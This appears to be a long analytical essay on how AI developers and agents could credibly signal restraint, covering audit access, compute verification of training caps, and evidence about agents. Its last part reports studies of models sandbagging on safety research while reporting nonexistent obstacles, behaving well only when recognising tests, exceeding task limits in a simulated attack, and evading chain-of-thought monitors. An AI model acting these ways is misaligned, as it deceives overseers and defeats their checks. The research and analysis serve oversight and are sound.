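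These limits matter because a careless developer could use them to keep auditors away from the employees and records that would expose it, which may raise its chance of passing from, say, 10% to 60%. A careful developer loses little by giving auditors more access, except where its secrets really are at risk.

thezvi raises a more serious objection, that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They ask whether its models misbehave and whether its tests and monitors would catch them. The answers may be very useful, but a developer can have excellent monitors and still release a dangerous model to keep up with a rival. METR's agreement with Anthropic does cover the company's practices. An evaluator there could find out, for example, whether managers had overruled a safety team before a release, which is closer to the question of restraint.

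### Trade secrets and the right to complain

Developers have good reasons to limit what auditors can see and publish. Evaluators who work inside a company see how it trains its models, and they might later work for a competitor. Publishing details of a flaw may also help attackers exploit it before the company can fix it. Anthropic (2023) told the US government that auditors should be security-conscious and able to protect valuable intellectual property.

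Information that evaluators need to judge a risk may also be a trade secret. For instance, if a training method teaches a model to deceive its overseers, an evaluator can hardly explain the danger without describing the method.

*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, reported that on 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Three days later, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, though it kept the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it wanted to remove confidential information but not approve whole reports.

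Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This condition is easier to defend. If the deadline is fixed, publication is only delayed, so a careless developer still has to fear the findings. Without a fixed deadline, the developer could delay publication until nobody cared about the model any more.

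Evaluators have mostly accepted that developers may keep some secrets, but have asked for the right to say publicly when information is withheld. METR proposed private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Transluce will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI declined. Apollo Research can report what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

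Readers can treat a developer's refusal of an evaluator's request as evidence about how careful the developer is. Suppose careful developers would refuse a certain request 30% of the time, to protect real secrets, and careless ones would refuse it 60% of the time. A reader who was 50% confident that a developer was careful should lower that to 33% after a refusal. A refusal is stronger evidence of carelessness when careful developers seldom have a reason to refuse, so evaluators learn most by asking for things with little commercial value, such as the minutes of a meeting about whether to release a model.

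Under the agreement, Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may include its most capable ones. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report and may act on it, but regulators and the public will have to trust the committee, even though an outside audit was supposed to make that kind of trust unnecessary.

### The White House accord and audit laws

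On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the White House. It encouraged them to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". Formosa Deportiva notes that the accord did not specify who would pay the evaluators, how much access they would have or whom they would report to. A signatory can therefore choose and pay its own auditor, and agree with that auditor on what to make public.

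OpenAI said that its November assessments supported its commitments under the accord, but didn't mention Altman's promise of 12 September. thezvi finds the claim about the accord plausible, but takes the omission as a sign that OpenAI is retreating from the stronger promise. The accord requires so little that a careless developer could easily comply with it.

Some developers have called for compulsory audits. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, proposed that the law require developers of the most advanced models to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. State lawmakers have also taken up the idea, in Illinois through bill SB 315 and in California through a registry of AI auditors.

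If the law requires audits, careless developers can no longer avoid them, so having an audit stops being a signal and only the result is informative. Outsiders will learn little from the result if developers can still choose a lenient auditor. Gujarat's old system required audits, and a plant that didn't submit one risked closure. It also had the equivalent of a registry, since the state certified auditors, reviewed them every two years and could strike off those who cheated. Even so, nearly three in ten audit readings were falsely reported as within the limit.

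A registry would do more good if a public body used it to assign auditors, paid them from a fund that all developers had to support, and sent a second team to repeat some of their work. No AI developer has yet submitted to all of this. Anthropic compares METR to the examiners that regulators station permanently inside large American banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But a bank doesn't choose its examiners and can't ask them to leave.

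## Physical and cryptographic checks on limits to AI training

An outside auditor learns mostly from the records and staff that a developer makes available. Outsiders can also use physical evidence to check a claim to have capped or stopped training, because training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, which use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat. A developer with too few chips can't have trained a very large model. Its small stock of chips is therefore an index signal, since a physical constraint ties it to a limit on training. But the signal only shows that the developer is unable to train such a model, and it may own few chips only because it can't afford more.

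### The largest run a site could make

Training a model consists of a huge number of additions and multiplications, which researchers call operations. The most that a site can perform is

chips × peak operations per second × seconds × utilisation

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) made the first detailed proposal for checks of this kind. It gives the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power, as about 10^15 operations per second. A site that runs 10,000 H100s for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 40% utilisation, meaning 40% of their peak speed, can perform 3.1 × 10^25 operations.

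| H100s at the site | Approximate power | Largest 90-day run at 40% utilisation | Largest 90-day run at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 3.1 × 10^24 | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3.1 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^25 |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3.1 × 10^26 | 7.8 × 10^26 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 MW | 3.1 × 10^27 | 7.8 × 10^27 |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four would ban training runs above a fixed number of operations. One sets the limit at 10^24, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. A site with 10,000 chips could exceed either of the lower limits within 90 days, but would need more than three years to reach 10^27, even at full utilisation. A cautious inspector should assume full utilisation, because the site may be more efficient than most.

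The power column gives a second check, because a site whose supply can't exceed 10 MW can't be running 100,000 H100s, whatever its owner has declared. The inspector still has to know which chips the site uses, since a newer chip may perform more operations for the same electricity.

This bound can clear only owners with few chips. About 320 H100s running at full speed for a year would reach 10^25 operations, and the leading developers own far more. They also need chips to answer customers' questions, so a developer that has stopped training may still have data centres full of hot, busy chips. It could switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off, but it would then lose its customers. If the chips stay on, inspectors need to know what they have been doing.

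### Records that a developer can't change later

Shavit's proposal relies on hashes, which are short strings of characters computed from files. Anyone who has the file can compute the same hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file or, in practice, find a different file with the same hash. A developer that hands over the hash of its training records in March therefore commits itself to those records without revealing them. If it produces an altered version in June, the new version's hash won't match the one from March.

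The hash doesn't show that the records were true in March. To check that, Shavit suggested that each chip's built-in software copy part of the model from the chip's memory at random moments and store a hash of the copy. The developer would keep a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read the stored hashes and ask for the transcript that accounts for each one. A registry would track every chip from the factory to its owner, so that inspectors would know which chips to sample.

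Shavit estimated that if the world had ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run well above 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end. If each inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that there are now 20.2 million chips, which would require roughly twice as many inspectors if the chips were as fast as Shavit assumed.

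The inspectors also have to test whether a transcript is genuine. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, and tiny differences between machines make the results of otherwise identical runs diverge. Inspectors can instead repeat a few short segments and accept a close match. If a developer divided a run into 1,000 segments and falsified 100 of them, an inspector who repeated 20 at random would have an 88% chance of hitting at least one false segment. If the developer falsified only ten, the chance would fall to 18%.

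The developer must not know in advance which segments the inspector will choose. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking scientists' training runs, selects segments using a random number generated only after the scientist has committed to the records. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a commitment to the model and data at every training step that a verifier could later challenge.

Shavit acknowledged that nobody had proved such spot checks reliable, and that researchers had already fooled earlier versions. But inspectors have one advantage, because the developer has to commit to its transcript before it knows what tests they will apply. Shavit suggested keeping some tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do.

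A cryptographic proof would be stronger, because it would show, without revealing the model, that each training step followed from the one before. But producing one still takes too much computing time to be practical. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), one such system for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) takes about 1,000 times as long per step as ordinary fine-tuning. At that rate, a 90-day run would take nearly 250 years on the same hardware.

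### What researchers have built

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, described six largely independent ways of checking large AI projects. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use outside devices, one to read the data passing between chips and the other to measure physical signs such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work.

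Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but many of the technologies had not yet been built or seriously tested. They expected a determined state could evade the chip-based and device-based checks until research had advanced considerably. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, though their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

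Researchers have since begun some of the missing tests. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded its current for 23.4 hours. Kimpson used the current recorded during permitted work, which was answering queries or sitting idle, to build a statistical model designed to flag anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training, including training that Kimpson had tried to disguise. Kimpson also reports two other studies from 2026 that used examples to build software that recognises training. The software was 97% accurate in one study and 98% in the other, but less accurate against some kinds of disguise that weren't in the examples.

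Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That is excellent for one chip, but a site with 10,000 such monitors would have more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need some way of combining them. The method also depends on a sound reference recording. If the recording leaves out some permitted work, the monitor may raise constant alarms, which at least alert the inspector to the problem, but if it is corrupt, the monitor can miss training with no warning. The test used a small model on a single chip, so it doesn't show how the method would perform in a working data centre.

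Other parts have been designed but not built. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a device that would hash and timestamp all the data entering and leaving a data centre. The operator could later be asked to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic.

### Hidden chips, better algorithms and secrets

All these checks apply only to chips that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work would leave about a million unaccounted for. Those chips are probably scattered among many owners, but if they were as fast as H100s and ran together at 40% utilisation, they could perform 10^27 operations in 29 days.

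Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most sites with 10,000 or more H100s, mainly from satellite images, if nobody is hiding them. Smaller sites are much harder to tell from ordinary buildings. They couldn't rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s that a state had deliberately hidden. The choice of threshold matters because, by the bound above, a small hidden site could reach a limit of 10^24 but not one of 10^27.

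Better algorithms make the problem worse, because they let a developer train an equally capable model with less computation. Suppose the computation needed halves every year. After three years, a run of 10^25 operations would produce a model that would once have taken 8 × 10^25. A government that wanted to keep the same models off limits would have to lower its threshold to an eighth of the original and look for smaller sites.

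The size of a training run is only a stand-in for danger. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that rules would ideally ban dangerous AI directly, but that people understand the dangers too poorly to write such rules. A cap on training also does nothing about existing models, which their owners can copy without leaving a trace in the inspectors' records.

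Secrecy limits the checks even at declared sites. A developer won't hand its model and data to a rival's government, and hashes alone don't let an inspector repeat any training. Shavit proposes a small computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The developer would load its files there, and the cluster would compare them with the hashes, repeat the chosen segments and report only whether the checks passed. Two hostile governments would first have to agree that neither had tampered with the machines. Baker and colleagues list building such clusters among the unfinished tasks.

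### What a verified pause reveals

If all of this worked and inspectors could prove that a developer had trained nothing for six months, they would know what its declared chips had done, but not why. The developer might have been worried about safety, short of money or waiting for better chips. In the earlier example of a pause after a public break-in, even perfect proof of the pause would leave confidence that the developer was careful at 54%. The proof also wouldn't show what the developer would do after the pause.

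Inspections can still be useful if they continue. If a developer would rather pause than race as long as its rivals also pause, it needs to know what they are doing more than why. Continued inspections would also make it harder to break a promise unnoticed, and a detected violation could trigger a penalty large enough to deter a careless developer. Neither use requires inspectors to work out which developers are careful.

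### Could a state prove its restraint?

Patell and Guest reach a similar result about American promises not to abuse a decisive lead in AI. They worry that adversaries who didn't believe such promises might start a war to keep the United States from gaining that lead.

In their model, a costly gesture can't distinguish a restrained government from an aggressive one. Suppose war would mean a loss of 20 for either kind of government, and using the lead to dominate others would be worth 50 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one. If the gesture would prevent the war, a restrained government would accept a loss of up to 20 to make it. An aggressive one would accept a loss of up to 70, because it would avoid the war and also get to dominate. The differential benefit therefore favours the aggressive government.

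If the penalty for breaking the promise were greater than 50, even an aggressive government would do better to keep its word. Both kinds of government would accept such a penalty to avoid the war, so adversaries would learn nothing about American motives, but they would be safe under either kind. One of Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas for a large enough penalty is for the United States to keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise, unless American forces reached them first.

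The United States could also try to make domination impossible, for example by building only AI systems that lack the necessary abilities. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. It would reassure adversaries completely if they could verify it, but they would have to confirm both that the known systems lacked those abilities and that no secret systems existed. Ruling out secret systems again means accounting for hidden chips. Patell and Guest think that a credible promise would be very hard to make if adversaries were certain that the United States would gain such a lead. If adversaries were unsure whether the United States would gain the lead, or whether it would want to abuse it, several weaker measures together might prevent a war.

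### Brundage's case for trying it out

Brundage, who co-wrote the six-part study with Baker, had argued earlier that finding credible signals of benign AI development was urgent. He expects more companies and armed forces to cut corners to avoid falling behind if they can't tell whether their rivals are taking precautions.

His standard requires more than compliance with a cap on training. Outsiders should be confident that an organisation won't cause a catastrophe by accident, that its statements about risks are complete and accurate, and that it isn't planning to harm others. They should also be able to see a change of plan early enough to respond. This is a practical answer to the problem of future conduct, because outsiders who have time to react don't have to predict what a developer will do. Tracking chips could help, because a developer that wanted to resume large training runs would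 first have to acquire chips or divert them from other work.

Brundage considers tracking computing power essential, because a government that might have a secret project will remain under suspicion even if it proves its known projects are harmless. He also wants a worldwide system of rewards for reporting false claims, modelled on the bounties American regulators pay for reports of financial fraud. A secret data centre needs staff, and a large enough reward might persuade one of them to reveal it.

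Brundage also recommends prominent trials like the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists tested whether they could detect underground nuclear explosions. Inspectors also regularly visit chemical factories to check that they aren't making weapons, under rules that protect trade secrets. Brundage suggests starting with companies, and thinks armed forces might eventually test one another's AI systems. But he accepts that they may choose not to, either because they want to look threatening or because proving they are harmless would mean giving up options they want to keep.

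## What an AI agent can show about itself

Chip records, audits and pledges are evidence about the organisation that builds an AI system. But the system may behave in ways its developer never intended, so even a careful developer can release an agent that lacks restraint. People who rely on the agent therefore need evidence about the agent itself.

### Asking to be corrected

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, suggested that an agent might reveal its objectives by how willingly it seeks human input. They compared a designer's instructions to an employment contract, since neither covers everything its writer wants. An agent may therefore pursue something else. An aligned agent, whose objectives are close to what people want, loses little when a person replaces its choice with their own, but a misaligned agent loses more.

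Suppose an agent faces 20 decisions and loses 3 points, measured by its own objectives, each time a person overrules it. A well-informed person would overrule an aligned agent once and a misaligned agent six times. Either agent would gain 10 points from being trusted with more important work.

| What people require before trusting the agent | Corrections (aligned / misaligned) | Net gain from complying (aligned / misaligned) |
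|---|---|---|
| It submits all 20 decisions | 1 / 6 | 7 / −8 |
| It submits any 14 decisions it likes | 0 / 0 | 10 / 10 |
| It accepts review of 14 decisions picked at random | 0.7 / 4.2 on average | 7.9 / −2.6 |
| It submits all 20, but reviewers notice only a third of the disagreements | 0.3 / 2 on average | 9 / 4 |

In the first row, only the aligned agent complies, so its willingness is an honest signal. The signal fails in the second row because the misaligned agent can tell when people would overrule it. It asks about the 14 decisions on which people agree with it and acts alone on the other six. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warned that the number of requests would probably not be enough. They thought a better design might also consider what the agent asks about.

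Randomly selecting decisions for review restores the signal with the same number of reviews, provided people know about all 20 decisions. How much the reviewers understand also matters, because an agent can ask permission and leave out the fact that would have led to a refusal. The misaligned agent in the last row comes out ahead this way.

A misaligned agent may also value trust more than an aligned one does, because important work gives it more opportunity to pursue its own aims. If trust were worth 30 to it, it would submit all 20 decisions, accept all six corrections and still gain 12. The differential benefit then favours the misaligned agent, as it favoured Patell and Guest's aggressive government.

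If an aligned agent is unsure what people want, their answers help it do better by its own objectives, so sending the honest signal by asking can be a net benefit to it. But in the game, the agent chooses whether to ask based on what it stands to gain or lose. A developer can instead train an agent to ask often, and the habit may then reveal little about how the agent would behave in situations its training didn't cover.

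### Clean records in tests

Developers test agents in artificial situations where misconduct would help them achieve a goal. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes 26 such tests, which Apollo designed with OpenAI. OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions, such as lying or sabotaging work, 13% of the time. After the model was trained to cite and apply rules against deception, the rate fell to 0.4%.

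The improvement is hard to interpret because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. In one test, o3 had to grade a record of its own deliberate underperformance, knowing that an honest grade would stop its release. It sometimes answered honestly only because it had worked out that it was being tested. After the training against deception, o3 mentioned being evaluated in 4.5% of samples, up from 2.3%. In a separate run, where OpenAI trained a model for capability alone, the share rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. Apollo Research found that reasoning about being evaluated causes o3 to take fewer covert actions.

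Suppose a misaligned agent misbehaves in a fifth of the tests it doesn't recognise as tests and in none of the ones it does, while an aligned agent never misbehaves. An observer who initially thinks an agent is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned then sees it complete 20 tests without misbehaving.

| Tests that a misaligned agent recognises | Its chance of 20 clean tests | Observer's confidence that the agent is aligned |
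|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 99% |
| 20% | 3% | 97% |
| 90% | 67% | 60% |
| All | 100% | 50% |

Recognising a fifth of the tests does little harm here, but the example assumes that the agent recognises them at random. If it always recognised tests for sabotage, a clean record in those tests would be worthless, however many there were. The 20.6% also includes only samples in which the model wrote down its suspicion.

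Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that by September 2026 Apollo had concluded that GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", because the model recognised tests so often. The next version showed even more signs of evaluation awareness, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Misconduct in a test should be more informative than good conduct, since an aligned agent has no reason to fake it. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra completed a simulated attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that Astra often recognised the limits of the task in its reasoning and exceeded them anyway. It exceeded them much less often when researchers stated that anything not listed was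 off limits. This is direct evidence of weak restraint, unless Astra knew the attack was simulated and treated it as harmless.

### Written reasoning

Many recent models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. If a model can't solve a hard problem without writing down its plan, and can't easily disguise what it writes, the text is close to an index of what it is doing.

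Early in 2026 this constraint seemed strong. Researchers gave models instructions about their reasoning, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking followed such instructions in only 0.3% of cases when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long. An earlier model that had to avoid the term "XOR" used it, detected the error, and then used it four more times. OpenAI considered the results encouraging.

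Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of cases, according to Financial Express. GPT-5.6 Sol had followed them in 16.1%, and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. These three figures are for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words). The 0.3% isn't directly comparable, because longer reasoning is harder for models to control.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it could sometimes underperform on purpose or carry out sabotage without detection. OpenAI based this mostly on tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. Forkast reports that a monitor reading only the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of cases in these tests. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning text, so it thought Astra might be able to evade monitoring mainly on tasks that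 need little reasoning.

The company also reported that Astra was better aligned than Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Better behaviour would explain the difference, but so would Astra revealing less in its written reasoning, if the monitor relied partly on that reasoning.

GPT-6 Astra's reasoning can be uninformative even when nobody has told it to hide anything. OpenAI's researchers noticed that on safety research it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. They then gave it matched coding tasks. It met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria when the work was described as safety research and 16% when it was described as capabilities research. The reasoning usually contained no obvious decision to do worse, according to the OpenAI post quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms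 on Safety Research Tasks*. Marcus Williams of OpenAI said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thought the model might find such tasks suspicious but avoid refusing them openly. Even if he is right, the chain of thought did not show why the work was poor.

The developer's choices partly determine how much a model writes down. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which repeats some of its internal computation before producing the next token and so can do more without writing. Several experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies taking the technique further. According to Inc. Russia, an OpenAI study also attributed the decline to training methods and the wish to save computing power. A small model with long written reasoning can sometimes match a larger one that writes little, and it is easier to monitor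 but takes more computation. According to the study, a model's control over its reasoning doesn't prove an intention to deceive, and models with more control weren't always better at evading monitors.

### Looking inside the model

A model computes with large arrays of numbers called activations. These are a more promising index than its written reasoning, because the model can leave a plan out of that reasoning, but anything it does depends on its activations. However, researchers can interpret only a small part of them.

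Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the activations of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model. They tested it on scenarios including one where the model conceals insider trading. When set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95–99% of deceptive answers. They still did not consider it good enough to be a robust defence against deception.

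If only one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, a probe that catches 95% of them raises about ten false alarms for each correct one. The probe is more useful when it doesn't flag an answer. Someone who thought the answer had a 10% chance of being deceptive could then lower that to about 0.6%. This holds only if the deception resembles the cases in the experiment, where researchers had instructed the model to deceive or given it an obvious reason to. A model that came to deceive in some other way might have different activations.

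Other methods try to trace how a model reaches its answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) wrote in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. In one case, Claude said it had added two numbers by carrying the one, but the trace showed that it had used a different method.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams could examine the model's internals and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only converse with the model and failed. Because the successful teams also had the training data, the experiment doesn't show that access to the internals alone would have been enough.

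None of these methods had replaced the chain of thought by the time OpenAI released Astra. OpenAI said it was investigating activation monitoring, but Tomek Korbak, whom the company dismissed in October, had written in a post that monitoring written reasoning "has no good substitute now" (quoted in The Stack).

Training could also weaken the link between activations and conduct. If a developer rewards a model for not triggering a probe, the model may stop deceiving, or it may deceive in a way the probe doesn't detect. Outsiders would need to know how the developer had used the probe, and they usually need the developer's permission to examine the model. Even a perfect reading would show only what the model was computing at that moment, which may not predict how it will act when restraint requires a greater sacrifice.

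### Bonds posted by agents

An agent could also have money at stake. On the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, operators of programs that validate transactions already deposit at least 32 units of its currency, and lose some of it if a program signs contradictory statements. The network can detect a contradiction automatically, but whether an agent has exceeded its instructions is often a matter of judgement, so somebody would have to decide when it loses its deposit.

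AI agents can't legally own property, so the money posted as a bond belongs to a person or company. The bond gives that owner a reason to choose and supervise the agent carefully, and it may reveal how confident the owner is. But losing the bond deters the agent only if its objectives give some weight to the owner's money. Otherwise, the agent is in much the same position as Shavell's firm with no assets.

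Reputation can serve as a bond for an agent without money, but only if the agent can't easily discard its name. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, examined this problem among people who meet online. When anyone can return under a new name, it makes sense to distrust newcomers until they have earned a good record. Suppose an agent can gain 10 by cheating, and a new agent must first do 30 jobs at 0.4 below the normal price. Starting again under a new name costs 12, which is more than the agent gains by cheating. An honest agent also pays the 12, but only once.

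Copying an agent can also make its stake too small. A stake of 50 is ample if one agent can gain 10 by cheating, but 100 copies sharing that stake could gain 1,000 by all cheating at the same time. Each copy would need its own stake, or the copies would need a limit on their combined business.

Copying helps in one respect, because copies of the same model have much the same dispositions, so misconduct by one is evidence about the rest. If customers could verify which model they were dealing with, misconduct by any copy could damage the reputation of all the others. The developer could still escape a bad reputation by retraining the model slightly and giving it a new name.

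### When effort becomes cheap

People without money or a reputation can sometimes show they are serious by putting effort into something. Wojtowicz and DeDeo trace this to the "one person, one brain" principle. Nobody can buy a second brain, so attention given to one task is unavailable for another. They cite experiments by Glikson and Asscher in which people judged an apology less sincere, and were less willing to forgive, if its writer had relied heavily on AI. Using AI only to correct spelling or grammar did not have these effects.

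An AI agent's attention isn't scarce in this way, because its operator can run another copy. A long, thoughtful explanation of why the agent will respect its limits takes almost no effort to produce, whether or not it will respect them. The labour market offers a measured example of what happens when AI makes a signal this easy to produce.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications on Freelancer.com, a site where people bid for short contracts. They divided their data, which ran from January 2021 to July 2024, at the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They used a language model to score how well each proposal fitted the job, from 0 to 18, and click times to estimate how long the applicant had spent on it.

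Before ChatGPT, applicants spent an average of a minute and a half on a proposal, and those who took longer wrote better-tailored ones. The same worker also tailored a proposal better when they spent more time on it. A proposal one standard deviation better raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $25.67, on jobs that mostly paid between $30 and $250. Better proposals also predicted that the worker would finish the job with a five-star rating.

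In the last four months of the data, employers still gave some weight to the same improvement, but it was worth only $14.85. The average score had risen from 5.16 to 7.50, and to 11.88 for proposals written with the site's own AI tool. Among applicants who used the tool, those who had spent longer had lower scores. Proposals no longer detectably predicted a five-star result, so the signal may no longer have contained any information, though this test covered 1,659 hires, compared with 8,185 before.

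To isolate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert fitted a version of Spence's model to the earlier data and simulated the market without written proposals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. More able workers also tended to have higher costs, so they couldn't make up for the lost signal by bidding less.

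*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the same site over eight months around the launch of its AI tool in April 2023. Only workers with certain paid memberships could use the tool, so the researchers could compare them with workers who couldn't. Using it raised the match between a letter and the job description by 1.31 standard deviations, and workers who had previously written generic letters improved most.

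The correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%. It fell by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it. Employers couldn't see who had used the tool, so applicants who hadn't used it lost credibility too, though some of them may have used ChatGPT. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages. This is consistent with the simulation, which predicted only small changes in both and a larger change in who was hired.

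Employers turned to evidence that AI couldn't write for the applicant. The link between a worker's reputation on the site and getting a reply became 22% stronger, which helps established workers and may shut out good newcomers. Even a careful agent would be in the same position as these newcomers if it operated under a new name.
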